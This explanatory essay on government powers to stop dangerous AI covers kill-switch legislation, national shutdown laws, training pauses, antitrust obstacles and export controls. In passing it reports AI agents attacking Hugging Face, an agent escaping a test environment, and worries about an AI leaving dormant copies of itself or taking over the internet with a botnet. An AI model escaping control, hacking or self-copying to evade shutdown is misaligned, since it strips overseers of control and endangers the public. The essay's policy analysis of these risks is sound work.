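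The AI Kill Switch Act would create the missing power to order an AI model out of use. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

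The power would apply after a loss of control or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, as TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* explains. In *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, Rozen (2026) reports that loss of control means a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day.

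In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

The bill covers less than its title suggests. Broadband Breakfast explains that it applies only to systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. A company that sells access to such a system is covered only if the system brought in $500 million or more in the previous year. Read literally, this could exclude a new model because it would have no revenue from the previous year. The bill also exempts incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of an unreleased model,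 so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

The stolen model has only a handful of vetted customers, so it would probably fail the revenue test as well. Even if it passed, the Secretary's order would go to the company, which cannot switch off the stolen copies.

Ordinary criminal law gives American officials more power against the thieves. In April 2011 a federal court let the government take over the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of computers infected with malicious software, and send the infected machines a command to stop running the software. A judge could issue a similar order for rented servers in the United States. In the stolen-weights case all the servers are abroad, so American officials would need help from the governments there.

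### China, Korea and Britain

China probably has the broadest powers, although its AI rules mostly concern illegal content and consumer services. Under 2023 measures, regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Rules for human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep relevant records.

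These rules rest on a general emergency system, which the Emergency Response Law divides into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The national plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, but the guidelines that apply the system to AI are not binding. Zhang and colleagues propose that the response phase include suspending access to critically dangerous models, but this is not Chinese law. Officials who wanted to isolate a data centre would probably not wait for an AI statute, because the emergency law already lets authorities restrict the use of equipment and facilities, and the Cybersecurity Law lets them temporarily limit network communications in a particular region with the State Council's approval.

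South Korea has had an explicit "emergency shutdown" power since 2020. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, user or provider to activate a shutdown when this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. An attack on hospitals would meet that test, but an attack on payment systems might not. The recipient of a request must comply unless it has good cause not to. The power is weak in practice because the science ministry can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, and no agency is in charge of using the power. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

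Britain has much less power to do this. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (quoted in Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the think tank's 34 proposals, told TIME that ministers relying on old laws might pull levers that were "not really attached to anything". The proposals include powers to compel companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models.

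Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the government's AI Security Institute can advise a developer on reducing a risk but cannot make the developer do it. Ministers can make temporary regulations in an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and these could perhaps cover a data centre. But they would have to write the regulations while the attack was under way, and they did not use this power even during COVID-19.

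Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The bill itself went to the House of Lords in June 2026 with new security duties for data centres, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). Sobel's amendment fits the stolen-weights case better because it targets the data centre rather than the developer. A close American ally with that power could shut down the copies in its territory on the day it learned where they were.

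### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, tried to measure how often harmful AI systems keep running even though someone could have stopped them. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 by what had stopped each system and what could have. Perez settled their disagreements, mostly by rules he had registered in advance. After he removed 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

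Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or about 80 percent. Among the other 241, companies withdrew their own product in 76, government agencies intervened in 58, courts intervened in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical switch inside the system stopped it in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have used an existing means and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had put one in place. Perez attributes 506 of these to missing legal authority and 126 to missing technology.

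The pattern reverses in the cases most like an emergency, where the missing element was usually technology rather than law. Technology was the missing element in 51 of the 64 cases of physical harm, and in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that acted with little supervision. Only six of those 30 were software agents, and most of the rest were vehicles or robots, so the study offers very little direct evidence about a hacking model that has escaped human control. It does suggest that a law authorising a shutdown would achieve less than hoped unless companies had also been required to build and test the means to carry one out.

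The 80 percent figure also calls for caution. Databases of harms rarely include stops that quietly prevented harm, and Perez did not count products withdrawn after the damage was complete. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80 percent of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 percent. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed and changed their answer in five.

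His coding rules also treated deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap. He used this rule to settle disagreements in 78 cases. If those cases were classified as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80 to 68 percent. The models also applied the rule themselves in many other cases, so the share could fall further. Perez's broad conclusion that institutions stop more systems than built-in switches do is much more reliable than his exact split between law and technology.

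He also surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement or power to stop a system or service: the EU AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. That share somewhat understates how common such powers are, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and the survey leaves out general laws that could also apply to AI. Article 93 is the only binding provision he found that applies to a general-purpose model itself. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, comes closest to fully setting out who must do what. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can require them to do so.

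### Acting together and starting again

Even these seven leave out much of what a working shutdown needs. Perez found no instrument that provides for a halt in several places at once, and none that covers the servers running an agent, the chips or the power supply. The EU's rules set out who must inform whom about a dangerous system, but don't require anyone to confirm that it has stopped. Companies that jointly run a service have no duty to help one another shut it down.

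Voluntary cooperation can work for a while. When the Conficker worm began spreading in late 2008, antivirus firms, internet service providers and the companies that manage domain names worked together to contain it. One participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The thieves in the test case would need only one uncooperative data centre to keep the model running.

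A badly planned stop can also do harm. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train's locomotive and, following railway instructions, left its engine off. The engine had been maintaining pressure in the air brakes. As the pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and killed 47 people. A hospital that uses a model to decide which patients to see first could face similar harm on a smaller scale if it suddenly lost the model. Perez would therefore require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI.

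The biggest omission is that none of the forty instruments specifies who may allow a stopped system to resume, or on what evidence. Aviation regulators have had to decide this repeatedly. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, European regulators followed on the 12th and the United States on the 13th. The American ban lasted until November 2020, when the regulator specified the repairs that each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The American order had set no return date, and the return depended on a remedy for the fault rather than on finishing the accident investigation.

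Malicious users make restarting harder, because repairing the product doesn't remove them. Gruetzemacher argues that responders must eliminate the threat before relaxing any containment, or it will return. He is concerned about an AI system that leaves dormant copies of itself, but ordinary criminals can also come back. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, another network of infected computers, and by November it was running again.

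### What a declaration could add

An international declaration would not give governments the legal powers they lack. It would be most useful for getting governments that do have powers to use them at the same time. If the American ally disconnected its servers on Monday and the rival waited until Wednesday, the thieves would have two days to move. If both disconnected at the same time, the thieves would have no warning. The public announcement would have to wait until the servers were off.

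Police forces already coordinate this way without a declaration, as they did in the Emotet operation. They are less likely to have a working relationship with a rival government, or with a country that has no AI agency. Both might accept a request from an international body more readily than one from Washington. If the rival still refused, the other two would have to decide whether cutting off part of the operation was worth revealing what they knew.

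Governments would also need to act on the same technical information. A single notice could update the details from the first alert, add ways to recognise altered copies, and include the investigators' level of confidence. Chatham House recommends using existing channels between technical experts and policymakers for this kind of work. The notice would need reliable authentication, because someone might forge one to cause a shutdown.

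The instructions should cover what to keep. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the weights and operating records when they stop a system. That is sensible at the developer's own site, but in the stolen-weights case it would leave three foreign governments holding an exceptional hacking tool. The notice should therefore ask them to preserve the records and delete the weights, although nobody could be sure that the rival had complied.

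Precise evidence would also help national orders survive in court. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a federal judge blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the ban and issued a similar one, but the court challenge had delayed it. An order against named servers or one version of a model would be easier to defend than an order against "advanced AI".

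Finally, the notice could set the conditions for restoring service. Innocent customers of an isolated data centre should be reconnected once the operator shows that those customers' machines are clean. For a faulty commercial model, the developer would repair the defect, independent testers would repeat the test that exposed it, and the service would return in stages. Perez proposes that national stop orders expire after a short period unless the authority shows that they are still necessary. A dangerous model could come back online if its order simply expired, so a government should be able to cite any condition the developer has not met as grounds for renewal.

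Each regulator would still make its own decision, but a developer would not have to prove the same repair through different tests in dozens of countries. A government that kept a foreign competitor's model offline after the model passed testing would have to explain why.

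## Could a declaration pause the training of new models?

A declaration could recommend a pause on training, but only the Security Council could make the pause binding. The United States has no statute written for halting a training run. Each company would be free to decline the recommendation, and companies that agreed with one another to follow it could be sued.

A training pause would do little in the stolen-weights case, since the thieves are running a model that already exists. It suits an emergency in which the danger comes from a system still in development. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

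### What would have to stop?

A call to pause AI could mean a ban on new training runs above a certain size, a freeze on runs already under way, a halt to automated AI research, or a delay in releasing finished models. Each version needs a measurable limit so that developers and inspectors can tell what is prohibited.

A ban on large new runs needs a limit on training compute and a rule for adding it up. Without that rule, a developer could train a model to just under the limit, save it, and call the next stage a new run. California's SB 53 counts later training together with the original run.

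Pausing current training runs would require a list of them. Developers could stop and resume without losing much work because they save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. The main cost would be idle equipment. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million, though the owner could use many of them to serve customers in the meantime.

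Automated AI research is harder to define. AI agents already write code and run experiments for the companies that make them, so a halt needs a measure of how much of the research they do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The share would be easy to dispute, since an engineer could count code that an agent wrote and the engineer only approved as human work. A cap on the chips research agents may use would be cruder but easier to check.

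Anyone can see whether a company has delayed a release, and officials could use the time to test the model, as under Executive Order 14409's voluntary scheme. But the company can keep using the model internally during a delay. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last well ahead of anything the company was selling. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also came from an internal test, which delaying a release would not have prevented.

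### How far a run gets while officials deliberate

Suppose a developer starts a run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that 40 percent of this capacity does useful work. Together the chips perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Two weeks of deliberation would take up almost half of that time. The WHO took five days to issue formal recommendations on Ebola, which is 17 percent of the run, and the oil-sharing treaty allows 23 days, or about 80 percent. The same chips would pass the 10²⁴-operation limit in the draft treaties in under seven hours.

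The run could finish even sooner, perhaps in 15 days, because developers can train with less precise numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. Officials who met for two weeks would then be deciding whether to pause a nearly complete run.

Freezing training first and deliberating afterwards would make more sense. A treaty or national law could stop all runs above the limit for 72 hours once someone confirmed a trigger, and officials could use that time to decide whether to extend the freeze. A mistaken 72-hour stop would cost about $14 million in idle chips at the price above. Announcing a pause that began the following month would be counterproductive, because developers would hurry to start or finish their runs before the deadline.

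Developers can test the copies of a model that they save during training. Officials should ask for results from the latest copy as soon as the freeze begins, because the proportion of the run completed does not show how dangerous the model is.

### Why a limit of 10²⁶ would miss most new models

California uses the figure of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that amount. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as 机器之心 reported. That count includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

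A ban on new runs above 10²⁶ would therefore not have affected most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, though it might have blocked the largest ones. Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 needed about three times the limit and that a bigger model planned for January 2027 will need about fifteen times the limit. These are an outsider's estimates, and Nesov had already lowered some earlier ones because of Anthropic's disclosure.

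A lower limit would help, but any fixed number becomes less useful over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says better algorithms and data cut the training compute needed for a given level of ability severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. At the tenfold rate, a developer who needs 100,000 chips for a month-long run today could get the same result in a month with 10,000 chips a year from now and 1,000 chips two years from now. Smaller groups of chips are harder for inspectors to find.

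This is a serious problem for agreements meant to last for years. The commenter backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal for an international slowdown that would publish advances in algorithms. The plan assumes that inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to exploit those advances. If fewer chips are enough, a secret project is easier. Another commenter concluded that such a pause could not last as long as its designers had assumed.

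Falling compute requirements are a much smaller problem for an emergency measure that lasts a month. Even at the tenfold rate, the compute needed for a given result falls by only about 17 percent in that time. A declaration could therefore still use a compute limit, provided the limit was well below 10²⁶ and had an early expiry date. Renewing the pause would require recalculating the limit.

### What AI companies and their staff proposed in 2026

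In July 2026, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement on pacing frontier AI, which Constantin counts among the calls that preceded OpenAI's proposal. The signatories had no power to commit their companies. A 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training had drawn far more signatures, but no company paused.

In September, Dario Amodei set out a plan for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm the work, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted to change pace because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He worried that within six to twelve months a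 more capable group that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but no company can carry out the other two alone.

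On 30 November Amodei added detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes American legislation on risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pace of the frontier. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

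Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14-day waiting period absurdly short for the danger that Amodei describes (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). That is a fair criticism of the period as protection against runaway self-improvement, but it is less persuasive as a criticism of the design, because a government could lengthen the period. The weak point is the phrase "advances the frontier", which is harder to measure than a number of days. A company that judges this for itself could decide that a new model doesn't qualify.

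OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits on what models can do, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea and added that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They did not give a figure for the first limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke its promise.

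### Could perplexity serve as the limit?

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the fragment that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right fragment a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a legal limit would set a minimum perplexity that models could not go below.

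Researchers can calculate pretraining loss before a model learns to follow instructions, and it has remained useful while many tests of particular skills have become too easy. It can also show a change in the pace of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If governments had set a floor 0.05 below the loss of the best existing model, developers would have taken more than two years to reach it at the old rate, but less than four months at the new one.

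But loss describes only the first stage of training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces the attempts that succeed. A limit based on loss misses what a model gains there, which is one of three drawbacks that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article from a Japanese news site, gives his figures for several OpenAI models, with a combined score for their abilities:

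| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table and still scores well below o3. A loss floor of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

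Kaplan also warns that developers can change the measured loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. A floor would encourage them to focus more on reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also points out that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Each company currently measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not the values.

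Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including overall ability, skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That is more sensible for a permanent system. In an emergency, more measures would mean more to argue about, whereas a data centre's operator can estimate compute from the number of chips and the hours they have run. A declaration could use compute to decide which training runs to freeze immediately, and ability tests to decide which may resume.

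### Checking that training has stopped

Inspectors can check a freeze most easily when they know which training run it covers and where the chips are. They could read the records of the software that assigns work to the chips, confirm when the developer last saved the weights, and watch the building's power use. Amodei's embedded evaluators would already be inside the company, so they wouldn't need to wait for an invitation.

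METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried something similar. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. An American regulator might accept that arrangement, but Chinese officials deciding whether to keep their own companies' chips idle would probably want to see the evidence. Anthropic would have even more reason to withhold it from them.

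Watching only the leading developers would also leave a large gap. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Together with Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs at Google and Meta, it probably used less than half. Global capacity was then equivalent to around 20 million H100s, so the 100,000 chips in the example are about 0.5 percent of the total. Most of the remaining chips have ordinary uses, but inspectors would need data from cloud companies and national registers to know which ones had changed hands or purpose.

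Even inspectors in the right building could mistake training for commercial service, because a model generates enormous numbers of answers during reinforcement learning, much as it does when serving customers. A developer could use this resemblance to hide continued training, and measurements of power use alone might not reveal it. Small experiments to find better algorithms would be almost impossible to detect, and they could make the first training run after the pause much more powerful.

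How much undetected training matters depends on the reason for the pause. If a particular run has started to behave dangerously, stopping it achieves most of the pause's purpose, and undetected experiments elsewhere are a minor concern. If the aim is to stop anyone from getting ahead, a few undetected projects could defeat it. An emergency declaration should therefore avoid promising a general pause unless governments have already built an inspection system to detect such projects.

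### Why pausing together could be illegal

Companies have good reason to want a joint pause, because stopping alone gives their competitors an advantage. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output.

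A coordinated pause might fall into that group, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Good intentions might not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause that responds to catastrophic risks, which fall mostly on people who have bought nothing from the companies. A company's general counsel would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

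The risk depends on how the companies organise the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out four versions, in which developers stop voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to stop, accept the decisions of a shared auditor, or obey a law requiring them to stop. Felstead sees little risk in voluntary decisions but a great deal in a formal agreement. A shared auditor is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still shut down another company's work. He also points out that commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more credible but are good evidence of an unlawful agreement.

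Suppose an international body recommends a 30-day freeze on large training runs. If each company's board decides independently to comply, there is no agreement to prosecute under US antitrust law. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself to establish a violation. But if the chief executives hold a call and each promises to stop if the others do, a plaintiff can cite those promises as an agreement.

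A less certain case falls between those two, in which each company pauses knowing that the others received the same declaration. In 1939 the US Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had each accepted the same proposal from a cinema chain, knowing that the others had received it. A declaration addressed to every frontier developer would somewhat resemble that proposal, though it would come from a public body with no commercial interest. Companies could reduce the risk by recording their own reasons for stopping and sending any confidential evidence to a government instead of to each other.

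### The subscriber lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. The subscribers allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

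On this account, Amodei's September essay was the proposal. In it, he wrote that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and their decision to proceed without one as proof of intent.

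The plaintiffs stress that Congress has granted no exemption and that no agency compelled the conduct, but they don't argue that the safety concerns are false. Advice from an international body would neither grant an exemption nor compel the conduct. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that as of 3 October the judge had not certified a class, so the case did not yet represent other subscribers.

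In public statements, the companies talked about pace, but it is harder to find a promise by any of them to delay a particular model. The subscribers would also have to show that an agreement made them pay too much or receive a worse product. A joint response to a declaration could give the next plaintiffs firmer evidence, such as a start date, a list of paused runs and inspection reports.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law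 already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause would benefit the leading companies if it stopped a challenger from training its first frontier model, and even an honest safety discussion could turn to prices or release dates. Felstead also opposes a general exemption. But sharing the results of a dangerous-capability test is very different from agreeing to stop work, and companies can do much of that sharing without a waiver.

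### How a government order would help

A legal order would give the companies a much better defence against an antitrust claim. Felstead notes that if a statute required them to stop at a certain threshold, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Informal encouragement from officials would protect them less. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for official approval that they had not used.

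An order from a foreign government can also help companies defend against antitrust claims, though the defense can take years to succeed. American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C manufacturers in 2005 for fixing export prices, and the manufacturers replied that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. They lost at trial in 2013, with a judgment of about $147 million, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2021. Much of the argument was about whether China had compelled them, so an AI order should name the companies, training runs and dates, and say that compliance is compulsory.

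European law makes a similar distinction. The EU's highest court held in 1997 that companies are not responsible for anti-competitive conduct that national law requires, but can be responsible if the law merely encourages it. An American order would not automatically settle a European case, so a pause involving companies in several countries would need matching orders.

On the day of a declaration, frontier developers could lawfully join in asking the US government to order them to stop training new models. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the lobbyists hope to restrain trade. The developers could make this request while avoiding any promise to one another about what they would do if the government refused.

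### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

In the United States, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the President approve voluntary agreements between competitors after finding a possible direct threat to national defence. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a dangerous AI system could plausibly qualify as such a threat.

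The government must sponsor the agreement between competitors and supervise the meetings, and the Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. Companies that act within the agreement have a defence against federal and state competition claims, and a separate defence against some breach-of-contract claims. They lose the competition defence if they act in order to break competition law.

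The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section during COVID-19 to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment and medicines. The agreement allowing this took effect in August 2020, five months after the President declared a national emergency. In the example above, five complete training runs would fit in that time.

Officials could avoid that delay by drafting the agreement beforehand, including which event activates it, which runs stop, who inspects them, and when the pause ends. It is less certain that section 708 can legally support a pause, because governments have mostly used it to increase supply and nobody has tested it as a way to stop companies from making a product. The President would also have to want the pause, which is unlikely outside a crisis given the current administration's opposition.

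The oil-sharing treaty is a closer precedent for tying this kind of protection to an international decision. Congress gave American oil companies a limited defence under competition law for carrying out approved agreements under the treaty, because sharing oil in an emergency required competitors to exchange information and divide supplies. A similar statute for AI could let a prepared pause agreement take effect once an international body declared an emergency and the President confirmed it. The declaration would remain non-binding, but companies that followed it would have a statutory defence in court instead of having to rely on their good intentions.

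### The case against a pause, and the replies

A pause would delay benefits as well as dangers. Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is even partly right, many people could die because of a pause lasting years. A 30-day freeze would do far less harm, and hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models during it. The lost benefits are therefore a strong reason to require an end date, but a weaker reason to refuse a short pause when a developer has lost control of a training run.

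Amodei also considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic has warned that a company stopping alone would mostly change who is ahead. Scher and colleagues put the American lead over China at about six months, so a one-month American freeze would use up roughly a sixth of it, and a year-long freeze would eliminate it. A government might still accept losing a month to contain an immediate danger.

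In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making very advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, and that the United States cannot slow down for that long without an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the more modest view that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

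Lifland's plan depends on China seeing a pause as a reason to negotiate, but China could just as easily see it as a chance to catch up. The risk is smaller if the first pause is short and the United States says in advance what would make it resume training. Governments could also agree to stop only the kind of training run that caused the emergency, which would be easier for China to accept than a halt to all training.

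Some opponents expect a surge once the pause ends. Companies would continue to buy chips and look for better methods during the pause, then could use all the new chips and methods at once. After six months, the same chips would be about 1.7 times as effective for training if efficiency improved threefold a year, and about 3.2 times as effective at the tenfold rate. People would have less time to adjust to the next models than if those models had arrived one at a time.

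Part of the surge after a pause would not happen, because developers learn a lot from large training runs and would have done none during the pause. The rest would mostly bring them back towards the level they would have reached without the pause. Governments could spread out the surge by raising the permitted size of runs in steps, testing models' abilities before each increase. The pause order would need to include those steps from the start, because once it expired, companies could again train as fast as their chips allowed.

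## Might governments cut off exports of chips and access to models?

The United States has already restricted both chip exports and access to models without waiting for an international body. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from two of the company's models, and in November it extended its controls on AI chips to Chinese companies that rent the chips abroad. An AI emergency declaration would give supplier countries another reason to impose such restrictions and a better public justification.

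### Why a supplier would withhold

An export control is a state's legal power to forbid the supply of goods, software or technology to foreigners. After an official finding that some kind of AI is dangerous, governments will worry about who has it, and they can supervise customers at home much more easily than customers abroad. Governments reacted similarly to COVID-19. Germany banned mask exports in early March 2020, and by late April the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories with pandemic export restrictions. Those governments mostly feared shortages, whereas a government restricting AI exports would mostly fear misuse.

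A government could also use an emergency to gain on a rival. The United States has tried to slow Chinese AI since 2022, and a safety finding would let it present a new restriction as prevention. Officials can sincerely want both safety and an advantage, so other governments would struggle to tell which motive led to the decision.

American officials can also act fast. The Commerce Department can send a single company a private "is informed" letter saying it now needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, according to the legal website Just Security. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that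 the letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, is still a bill.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, used smaller AI systems called classifiers to block requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted cybersecurity defenders could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

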